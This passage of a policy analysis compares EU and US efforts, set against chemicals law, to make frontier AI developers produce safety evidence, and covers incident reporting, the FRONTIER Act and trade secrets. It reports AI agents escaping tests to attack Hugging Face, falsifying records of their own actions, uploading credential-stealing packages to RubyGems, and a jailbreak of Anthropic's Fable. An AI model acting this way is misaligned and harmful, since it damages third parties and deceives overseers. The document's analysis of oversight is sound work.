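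The Commission took a harsher tone in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported the requests on 9 October. The Commission has not published its assessment of the documents, but its questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), suggest what it still lacked. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected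 the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security since then. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

A company that voluntarily reports an accident decides how much to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic had already publicly disclosed their best-known incidents. A question about the total number of incidents is harder to answer selectively, because a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

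The larger dispute is whether the Act covers these incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented them as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Some lawyers think both incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release.

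The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* offers several answers to this objection. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes those an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", so Sol's involvement could make the whole episode reportable, including the internal model's part. Some legal scholars also argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait for the launch. The Act also requires adversarial testing, so it would be odd to treat every such test as exempt research.

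These arguments are fairly strong for a model that is already on sale or about to be, but weaker for one that a company never plans to sell. If they fail there, a provider could run its most dangerous experiments on internal models without having to account for them to the Office. The Commission may try to prevent this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. If a provider went to court, the court would still have to accept that theory despite the exemption.

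The outcome also affects what the Office can ask. Article 91 covers only information the Office needs to assess compliance with the Act, so a company could refuse questions about a test that the Act does not govern. The Office may lose time proving that a model falls under the law, much as EPA used to lose time proving that a chemical might be dangerous.

By early December, about eight weeks after its October requests, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. It had not announced a fine or corrective measure against either company.

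Eight weeks is quick compared with the four years EPA needed to get test results for 2-ethylhexanoic acid, but the Commission's request was easier to fulfil. It asked for accounts of past events, while EPA was waiting for new laboratory studies.

### Which incidents a provider must report

The Commission can ask about an incident only if it knows something has gone wrong. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, although it is unclear whether the Act required this.

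Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act defines that term only for AI systems, which are the finished products companies build with models. The Institute for Law & AI explains that legislators added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and did not adapt the definition. An incident counts if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack does not fit easily into any of these categories. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, and the attack did not damage any.

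The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that add "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model, and the Code of Practice contains similar wording. The institute thinks this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, partly because one of the guidelines' examples is a model that copies itself out of a secure environment. The breach in OpenAI's incident would be hard to call minor, because about 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of them took part in the attack, and some falsified the records of their own actions. But neither document binds a court, and neither explains how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

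In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident. It has not said whether it told the Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The company may have read the reporting duty narrowly, which would be similar to the defence DuPont offered in the PFOA case.

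The EU can fix some of this more easily than California can, because the Commission can amend its guidelines without new legislation. The institute wants the guidelines to state that attacks by models count, and to cover near misses that reveal a materially greater systemic risk. It also suggests promising leniency to providers that report all their incidents, as aviation regulators do for people who report mistakes. This would probably bring in more reports, but with full immunity a careless company could avoid punishment by reporting its mistakes quickly.

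### Staff, evaluators and informal dialogue

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A report by Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, about four times the size of the safety unit. Christoph says very few independent people can evaluate frontier models.

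The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may count against some of the best-qualified evaluators, who learned to test frontier models by working with the companies that build them. Existing ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the question.

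The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, should provide some help. They can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, and the Commission can appoint them directly as evaluators. The new panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, to advise it on testing. It has opened secure channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

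The Office prefers to avoid formal measures. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with providers a "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. EPA's experience somewhat supports this approach, since its negotiated agreements led to tests sooner than its rules did. A small office can also learn more from cooperative engineers than from lawyers answering written questions.

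The AI Office also has a stronger threat to negotiate with than EPA had, because it can move from a conversation to a formal request in weeks, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic. The danger is that it will accept answers it cannot check. Virkkunen's decision not to send the August questions to some leading developers may have been reasonable, but outsiders cannot judge it without knowing what those companies told the Office in private.

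In November, civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders. They pointed out that the Act's strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, starting with claims about computing power and evaluation results. The Commission could use the access it gained in August to check these claims, but it would need enough skilled people to repeat the tests.

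## United States, 2026: government access to models and the question of who must prove what

In January 2025, President Trump cancelled the federal requirement to report AI safety tests, calling it too burdensome. Less than 17 months later, his administration forced an American company to withdraw two models. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, so the administration relied on an executive order, export controls and requests that companies found hard to refuse. Members of Congress and one developer have since proposed rules on what evidence companies must produce and what the government must prove before it stops a model.

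### Voluntary access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

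Thirty days is close to the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, and it does not require developers to run tests or write reports. It also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

Trump's order has its own version of the circular problem. It selects models by ability, so the government has to test a model to learn whether the order covers it, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. President Biden's 2023 order avoided this problem by selecting models by computing power.

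The order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence for AI models. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

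The directive did not give details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, although Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. Anthropic also reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the jailbreak to find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

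Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this evidence look weak, but the directive gave outsiders nothing to compare with its account. The company also said that the US and British governments and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. If so, the US government already had access to the model, and Anthropic had done much of the testing that a safety law might require. Anthropic still could not have known which results would keep the model on the market.

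The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) reports that Anthropic also arranged for an older model to take over some routine tasks, including coding and debugging.

### Licensing in practice

OpenAI was about to release its GPT-5.6 models while Anthropic's were still offline. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. A second RANE report quotes OpenAI as saying that this process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the models broadly.

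*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none does alone. The government sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is liberal, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

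CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun choosing which organisations could use new models early, a decision that developers used to make. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases. No statute requires approval, so the review is formally voluntary, but industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, especially if somebody later found a safety problem. That risk leaves companies with much less freedom to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests.

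Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. His main objection is that nobody outside the administration can check how it uses this power. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether to label the company a supply chain risk, so officials had a possible motive to treat it more harshly than its competitors.

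### What the public can see

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Open-weight models from American companies are exempt, even though their developers cannot recall them if a later test reveals a danger.

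In September a non-profit group sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists what was still unknown, including which companies were taking part and the framework's legal basis. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to produce key documents. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reports that the White House withheld 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages.

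In June, the government reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI models to stop publishing its reports on what those models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how the NSA measures hacking ability could help a developer train a model to pass the tests, and a description of a working jailbreak could help criminals. It is less clear why the public should not know which companies take part, how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could lose access to the most important models.

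The arrangement may well give officials useful evidence, but it gives almost none to scientists, customers or legislators, who cannot tell whether a model on the market passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or was never tested. The threat of withdrawal works somewhat like a penalty default, though such a default encourages testing only if companies know what evidence will satisfy the government.

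### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress would replace much of this with written rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) names Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its five original cosponsors. Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules.

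The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, measuring monetary amounts over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
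| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an independent auditor every year; summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its risk controls, with reports at least every six months |

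Much of this resembles California's SB 53, but the bill would add a regulator who can set standards. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year. If those requirements called for a specific framework, a developer could no longer meet its duty with a vague one.

The bill also defines an incident more broadly. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face in July would probably have qualified. But the 72 hours start only when the developer has enough facts to believe an incident has happened, so the deadline would not have helped until Hugging Face alerted OpenAI.

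The annual outside auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially followed its own framework, while the independent verification organisation (IVO), also an outside reviewer, judges whether a very large developer's framework and other controls are good enough. An auditor might approve a company that followed a weak framework, but an IVO would have to report the weakness.

To get a licence, an IVO must show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and timely access to staff and systems. If the developer limits that access in any important way, the IVO must say so in its report, which goes to the government and the developer at the same time.

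An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough fix. This should discourage it from approving models too easily, which private pesticide laboratories sometimes did with chemicals. But the developer would still choose its IVO, and the bill would protect a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Much would depend on whether the Under Secretary was willing to revoke a licence when only a few organisations could do the work.

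The assessments could also take a long time to begin. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers have up to a year after the first suitable IVO receives its licence, so the duty would never start if no organisation qualified.

### Whether the government could order a test

The bill does not let any official order a developer to run a particular test. EPA, by contrast, could order a company to test a chemical by feeding it to quail, if the agency explained why it needed the result.

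The closest equivalent is the ad hoc assessment, which the Under Secretary could require of a very large developer at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the company had fixed a problem, or monitor a significant change in risk. The Under Secretary would not have to show that the model was dangerous. But the assessment would cover the developer's controls, and the IVO would normally decide which tests to include.

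The Under Secretary could influence that decision through rules. The bill calls for minimum requirements for both IVO assessments and frameworks, and the Under Secretary must approve each IVO's methods before granting a licence. A rule could therefore require every assessment to include, for example, a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. The Under Secretary would have to propose the rule, take public comments and possibly defend it in court. EPA needed years for this kind of procedure and had to repeat it for each group of chemicals, whereas one rule on AI assessments would cover every very large developer.

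In the earlier example, a developer replaced a $2 million trial on biological weapons with a cheap quiz by changing its framework first. The FRONTIER Act has the same 30-day rule as SB 53 for justifying such a change, but a very large developer would also have to persuade an IVO that the quiz was adequate, or accept a bad report. If it skipped a promised trial without changing its framework, the penalty could reach $1 million for each day the violation continued. By the tenth day, the maximum penalty would exceed $9 million, the level at which testing became the better choice in the worked example.

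### From a bad report to a suspension

Suppose an IVO reports that a model's safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate and recommends a fix. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. It replies that it will do nothing because the fix would annoy too many customers. Within a week, the IVO gives its opinion that this response is inadequate, and the developer has to pass that opinion to the Under Secretary. The public sees a redacted version of the original report.

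The model can stay on sale. The bill penalises developers who fail to send the required documents, but it contains no express penalty for rejecting a recommendation. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might cover rejected recommendations. But that phrase appears in a list of rules for the IVOs and may apply only to them.

To stop the model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgment. Normally the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. It could then ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. A final order would require a written finding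 with reasons and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed one could go to prison.

The bill therefore divides the burden of proof. Very large developers must let someone produce evidence about their models, even if no one suspects danger. The government bears the burden of persuasion, so a model stays on sale if the evidence is inconclusive.

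The government's burden may be lighter than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to disaster. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself is not close. An official could argue that any model that can seriously help weapon-makers and has poor safeguards already poses an imminent risk. A court might decide that "imminent" must mean more than that. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*, judges would settle the question themselves.

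The procedure also favours the Secretary. An officer appointed by the Secretary could run the hearing, and the bill does not define "adequate evidence". Courts normally could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued, and they could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. EPA had to meet the more demanding "substantial evidence" test when it restricted chemicals under the old law.

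The standard for the IVOs has a different weakness. Controls are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the probability of that disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the controls pass, but at 3% the loss is $30 billion and they fail. No existing evaluation can reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, so two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

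The FRONTIER Act would therefore make a private organisation weigh benefits at a stage where the EPA, since 2016, has had to ignore costs. This would discourage assessors from judging a useful model unsafe because of an unlikely danger. It would also let a developer defend weak safeguards by predicting enormous benefits, which is easy to do.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic said in its June statement that it wanted the government to have the legal power to block unsafe models, through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress.

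The draft would also require outside evaluations, but the evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves. To block a model, the department would have to prove its case in federal court. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

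Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

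The June episode is the best argument for Anthropic's approach. The company lost two products to a directive that gave no details of the danger, so it has good reason to want a judge to examine the evidence first. The FRONTIER Act would have given it a hearing, but a provisional order could have kept its models offline for up to 45 days, compared with the 19 days they were actually offline.

Going to court first would be dangerous if a model was already helping someone attack a power grid, because the harm would continue while the department prepared a full case. Even in less urgent cases, judges without technical training would have to weigh evidence about a model's abilities, and the draft would not let them give extra weight to the people who had tested the model. The table compares the proposals with the 1976 chemicals law and with what happened in June.

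| | To get evidence, the government must show | To stop the product, it must show | During the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 law, chemicals already on sale | A possible unreasonable risk, or large-scale production and exposure | An unreasonable risk, and that it chose the least burdensome adequate remedy | The chemical usually stays on sale |
| June 2026 order and export controls | Nothing, but the developer must agree to give access | No published standard | The model is offline |
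| FRONTIER Act | No danger, for a very large developer | An imminent catastrophic risk, at first to the Commerce Department's own hearing officer | The Secretary can suspend the model at once |
| Anthropic's draft | No danger; developers must have evaluations | An imminent catastrophic risk, to a court | The model presumably stays available until the court acts |

Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, including in its provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that carry out AI research. But the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could update it. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

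### Where the old problem returns

Both bills avoid the worst feature of the 1976 law, because neither requires a finding of danger before evidence is produced. The FRONTIER Act uses computing power, revenue and spending to determine which companies need an IVO. Officials can look up all three without knowing what a model can do.

Regulators would face the same circular problem with companies in the lower tiers. A developer that has spent $9 billion on AI would need an annual audit of whether it kept its own promises, but no IVO would judge whether those promises were adequate. The Under Secretary could not order an ad hoc assessment either. Officials who suspected that its model was dangerous would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk using the results of whatever tests the company had chosen to run, or evidence from elsewhere. Companies below 10^26 operations would not have to report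 incidents.

This matters more because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power or money, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The drafters presumably wanted to protect small companies from a regulator that kept expanding its reach. That fear is reasonable, but allowing the regulator to lower thresholds and requiring it to justify each change would have been less likely to repeat the 40-year wait over chemicals.

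The bill also tries to prevent another directive like the one in June. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still give a different reason, such as restricting exports to protect American technology. It could also cite a lesser risk, such as a narrow jailbreak that finds minor bugs, which would probably not count as catastrophic.

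### The effect on state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill does not name them, and a state could argue that a law already in force does not impose a "new" obligation.

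States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive because it rests on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the disclosure rules.

California's plan to require independent testing would probably be blocked. Its proposed emergency shutdown power might survive, because suspending a model is not one of the three areas. But Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

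The ban on state rules has no starting date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have at least a year to publish federal frameworks. During that time, they might not have to follow state or federal rules on frameworks. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one began.

Obernolte and Trahan had proposed a broader bill in June, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).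 The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects, but its ban on state rules has no end date.

The case for a national standard is that a developer releases the same model in every state, and one strong set of audits would be more useful than several overlapping ones. The case against it depends on how well the federal law would be kept up to date. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, argued in response to Anthropic's draft that a law that overrides state laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve. The FRONTIER Act does this better than Anthropic's draft because the Under Secretary would review the framework rules every year, but a regulator could still leave weak rules unchanged.

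Some opponents do not want government vetting at all. AEI prefers standards that the industry develops through experience. It concedes that this is slower and messier than licensing, but argues that licensing tends to protect established companies from new competitors. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by reserving its strictest duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion. Industry standards also face the problem that customers rarely reward a developer for testing whether its models could harm other people.

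On 16 September, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan urged House leaders to take up AI legislation (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next one.

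## Trade secrets and constitutional limits on compelled information, 1976 to 2026

A company that has to give a regulator its safety evidence may still want to keep that evidence from everyone else. In the United States, its two main legal arguments are that the information is a trade secret, which the law treats as a kind of property, and that a duty to report or publish violates its First Amendment right to free speech. Chemical companies relied mostly on the trade secret argument, while AI developers have begun to use both.

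### Secrecy under the 1976 chemicals law

Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act let companies mark information they sent to EPA as confidential. Congress made an exception for health and safety studies because it wanted the public to see them. But the exception did not cover information that would reveal how a company made a chemical or what proportions it used in a mixture, and companies often argued that a chemical's name would reveal this.

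Under the Act, a company could claim confidentiality without justifying the claim at the time, and the claim never expired. Creager reports that companies made such claims in the vast majority of their notices for new chemicals, and GAO's 2005 audit put the share at about 95%. EPA could challenge a claim, but this took a lot of staff time, and officials told GAO that they challenged about 14 a year. Companies had been filing more than 1,200 notices a year on average, so even if every challenge had concerned a new chemical, EPA would have questioned claims in only about 1% of the notices.

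Companies withdrew nearly all the claims that EPA challenged. This suggests that many companies asked for secrecy out of habit, but it does not prove that most claims were baseless, because EPA presumably challenged the weakest ones.

The Act let EPA share confidential information with other federal officials and with its contractors, but not with the states. State agencies could not see what EPA had when they planned for chemical spills or decided whether to restrict a chemical. A doctor treating someone who had been near a spill had no right under the Act to learn what the chemical was, although workplace safety rules later gave doctors a way to find out when the patient was a worker.

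To protect companies, EPA published health data under generic chemical names, which Creager says made the data of little use to researchers. A toxicologist could learn that a substance had harmed rats without learning which substance it was. By about 2010, EPA was withholding the identities of roughly 17,000 of the 84,000 chemicals on its national list.

Creager also points out that when a study was missing, outsiders could not easily tell whether nobody had done it or a company had not shared it. A university might therefore spend years repeating an experiment whose results were already in a company's files.

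Some of this secrecy was reasonable. The structure of a new chemical may be the most valuable thing a small company owns, and a rival that learns it can copy the product without paying for the research. Knowing that a solvent poisons fish doesn't help a rival make it, but the rival may be able to use the safety study to get its own product approved. Pesticide companies took their objection to this use of their studies to the Supreme Court.

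### Monsanto and advance notice

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to EPA to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress changed the pesticide law so that EPA could use one company's data to judge a competitor's application, usually in return for payment, and could publish health and safety data. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without fair compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

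In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Publishing a trade secret destroys its value, which depends on secrecy. Whether publication counted as a taking depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, so the answer varied with the submission date.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised then | Could disclosure be a taking? |
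|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing specific about secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | EPA would not disclose data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | The law set out how EPA could use and publish the data | No |

From 1978, a company knew the conditions for submitting its data and accepted them in return for permission to sell its pesticide. The Supreme Court thought this exchange could hardly be called a taking, as long as the conditions served a legitimate purpose. Monsanto could not stop EPA from disclosing even the data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, and had to seek compensation afterwards.

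A legislature that wants to publish developers' safety data should therefore say so before collecting it, and should be careful about promising secrecy. If Congress guarantees that certain AI reports will stay confidential and changes its mind five years later, it may have to compensate developers for publishing the reports they submitted under that guarantee.

Advance notice does not always protect a disclosure law from being struck down. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredient list, which the state could then publish. The companies knew the rule, but a federal appeals court found it unconstitutional in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). The Supreme Court also described *Monsanto* narrowly in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and held that selling ordinary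 food is not a special benefit that the government can trade for a company's constitutional rights.

Whether a chatbot is more like a pesticide or, as its developer would no doubt argue, a raisin may depend on what the law makes the developer disclose. Results from testing whether the chatbot can help with biological weapons look like the pesticide data in *Monsanto*, while a detailed recipe for the training data looks more like a list of cigarette ingredients.

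### The 2016 changes to section 14

When Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016, it made it harder for companies to claim secrecy and to keep it. A company now generally has to justify a secrecy claim when it makes it. Some information is exempt from this requirement, such as manufacturing processes, customers' names and the identity of a chemical not yet on sale. EPA must review every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need a justification, normally within 90 days.

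Claims that need a justification also expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The first claims made under the new law reached that limit in June 2026. Health and safety studies are still open to the public, with the old exception for details about processes and mixtures. EPA can now give confidential information to states that agree to protect it, and to doctors and nurses who need it to treat a patient. In an emergency, doctors and nurses can get the information first and sign the confidentiality agreement later.

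In effect, Congress required companies to produce evidence to justify keeping information secret. The quality of that evidence depends on what EPA asks for. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., faulted the agency for not asking whether competitors could work out a chemical's identity by analysing the product. If they can, secrecy mostly withholds the name from the public rather than from competitors.

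### Public-records requests

Even if a law does not require an agency to publish something, a journalist can request it under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts confidential commercial information. For decades, many courts held that when a company had been forced to submit such information, the exemption applied only if release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm.

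The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received in food stamps, and the department refused to say. The Court ruled for the shops, six to three, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is always necessary. The dissenters would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

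The decision matters for AI because the most informative safety results may be embarrassing to a developer without being useful to its competitors. Suppose a developer tells a federal agency that its model helped novices with laboratory work, and the agency has promised confidentiality. Under the old test, the developer would have had to explain how a rival could use that result to keep it from being released. Now it may be enough that the developer never published it. Legislators who want the public to see such results should require publication, because a records request is unlikely to produce them.

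### Who decides on a redaction

AI laws differ in how much control they give the developer over what others can read.

| Rule | Who removes material | Who has to justify it | Who can see the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, published documents | The developer | The developer, in the published version, as far as it can without revealing the secret | The developer must keep the removed material for five years but does not have to file it with the state |
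| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission protects the documents it receives | The Commission must ask only for what it needs | The Commission and the experts it appoints, all bound by confidentiality |
| FRONTIER Act, developers' own publications | The developer | The developer, in the published version | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security automatically receives it |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audits | The developer | The developer | The auditor; the bill is unclear about officials |
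| FRONTIER Act, assessments by licensed organisations | The developer | The developer, subject to official review | The assessor and the Under Secretary; the US attorney general on request |

SB 53 lets AI developers redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Nobody outside the company has to approve the redactions, and the law gives no official a right to inspect the redacted text on request. California's attorney general could demand it in an investigation, but he would first need a reason to open one.

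The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's emergency services division read a developer's whole safety protocol on request, except for anything federal law required the developer to remove. The governor then negotiated changes that weakened this rule and brought the law close to SB 53.

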